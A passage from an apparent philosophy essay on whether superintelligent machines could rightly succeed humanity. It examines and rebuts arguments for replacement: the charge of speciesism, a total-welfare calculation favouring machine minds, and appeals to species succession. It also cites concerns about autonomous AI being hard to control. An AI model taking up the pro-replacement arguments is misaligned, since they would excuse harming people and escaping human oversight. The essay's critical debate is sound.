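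Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their upper brains with artificial parts. An animalist has to say that humanity has gone extinct, because the organisms have not survived. Most people would probably say that humanity had survived, which favors the psychological approach. But that approach also has the surprising implication that, if a person's continued existence depends on memory, an event that wiped everyone's memories would be an existential catastrophe even if every body survived.

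But the thought experiment does little to support the case for succession, because the people in it keep their own minds. A superintelligent machine with a humanlike mind would be a new person, not a continuation of an existing one. If such machines killed everyone now alive, none of the victims would live on in them. Sauchelli allows that a functionalist might prefer a future with only machines to one with nobody, for instance if the machines had tried and failed to save people from an environmental disaster. He doubts that present AI systems are some of us, because he is not convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible outside biology.

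### The charge of speciesism

People who want humans to stay in charge have been accused of speciesism, or bias toward their own species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a being's pain matters equally whatever its species, so ignoring an animal's suffering because it is not human resembles ignoring a person's suffering because of their race. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recounts that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for treating silicon-based life as inferior to carbon-based life.

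One reply is that present machines may feel nothing, in which case they have no suffering to ignore. This reply holds only while machines feel nothing, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

A stronger reply accepts Singer's principle. If machines' interests count equally, so do people's, and eight billion people have an interest in staying alive and running their own lives. Equal consideration would forbid cruelty to conscious machines, but it would not entitle them to take over. Declining to build a machine also differs from mistreating one, because a machine that never exists has no interests to neglect.

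An advocate of succession could answer by adding up welfare. Suppose 8 billion people have 60 units of welfare each, and 80 billion machine minds would have 90 each. Replacing the people would raise the total from 480 billion to 7,200 billion, a 15-fold increase. But the same reasoning would justify a government in killing its unhappy citizens to make room for a larger, happier population. Most people find that monstrous even though everybody involved is human, so their objection cannot come from bias toward a species. The calculation also assumes that the machines could not exist alongside people.

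The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality more directly in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans, and he thought we should ask any human who agreed with them which side that person was on. People can be loyal to humanity without believing humans are superior, just as parents can put their own children first without thinking them better than other children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns similarly holds that it may matter to people that human bodies go on achieving things. Sauchelli replies that kinship needs a stronger justification if it is to guide important choices. He has a point, because people have used group loyalty to excuse a great deal of cruelty. Such loyalty is easier to defend as a reason to protect people than as a reason to harm anyone else.

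### Arguments that need the word "species"

Some arguments are less persuasive once machines are no longer called a species. One is that people should accept being replaced because species have always replaced one another. This presents a decision by a few companies as a stage in natural history. The conclusion would not follow even for real species, since smallpox was natural and people were right to eradicate it. Altman's remark that only one species can be dominant also depends on the word "species". It would not seem obvious that only one group of agents can have power, because coalitions and federations often share it.

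The charge of speciesism does not require machines to be a species. Torturing a lone conscious machine with no ancestors or copies would be as wrong as torturing one of a million such machines. Sutton and Moravec describe machines as our children, which requires descent of some kind. But parents and children normally belong to the same species, so calling machines a new species does not strengthen the comparison.

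The case for keeping humans in charge also doesn't depend on machines being a species. Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that superhuman AI would become first a second species and then a "replacement species". But his argument rests on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would make such systems able to act without people and hard for people to control. It would apply equally to one enormous system with no others of its kind. Tegmark's question of why humans should agree to give up their place doesn't depend on biology either.

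Aguirre does not rule out a successor forever. He thinks people might one day choose to build more independent systems, like wise and powerful benefactors, once they know how to do it safely. His disagreement with Faggella, who asks whether the successor would be worthy, is therefore partly about who decides. Aguirre insists that humanity as a whole should make the choice, rather than letting companies and countries racing each other make it by default.
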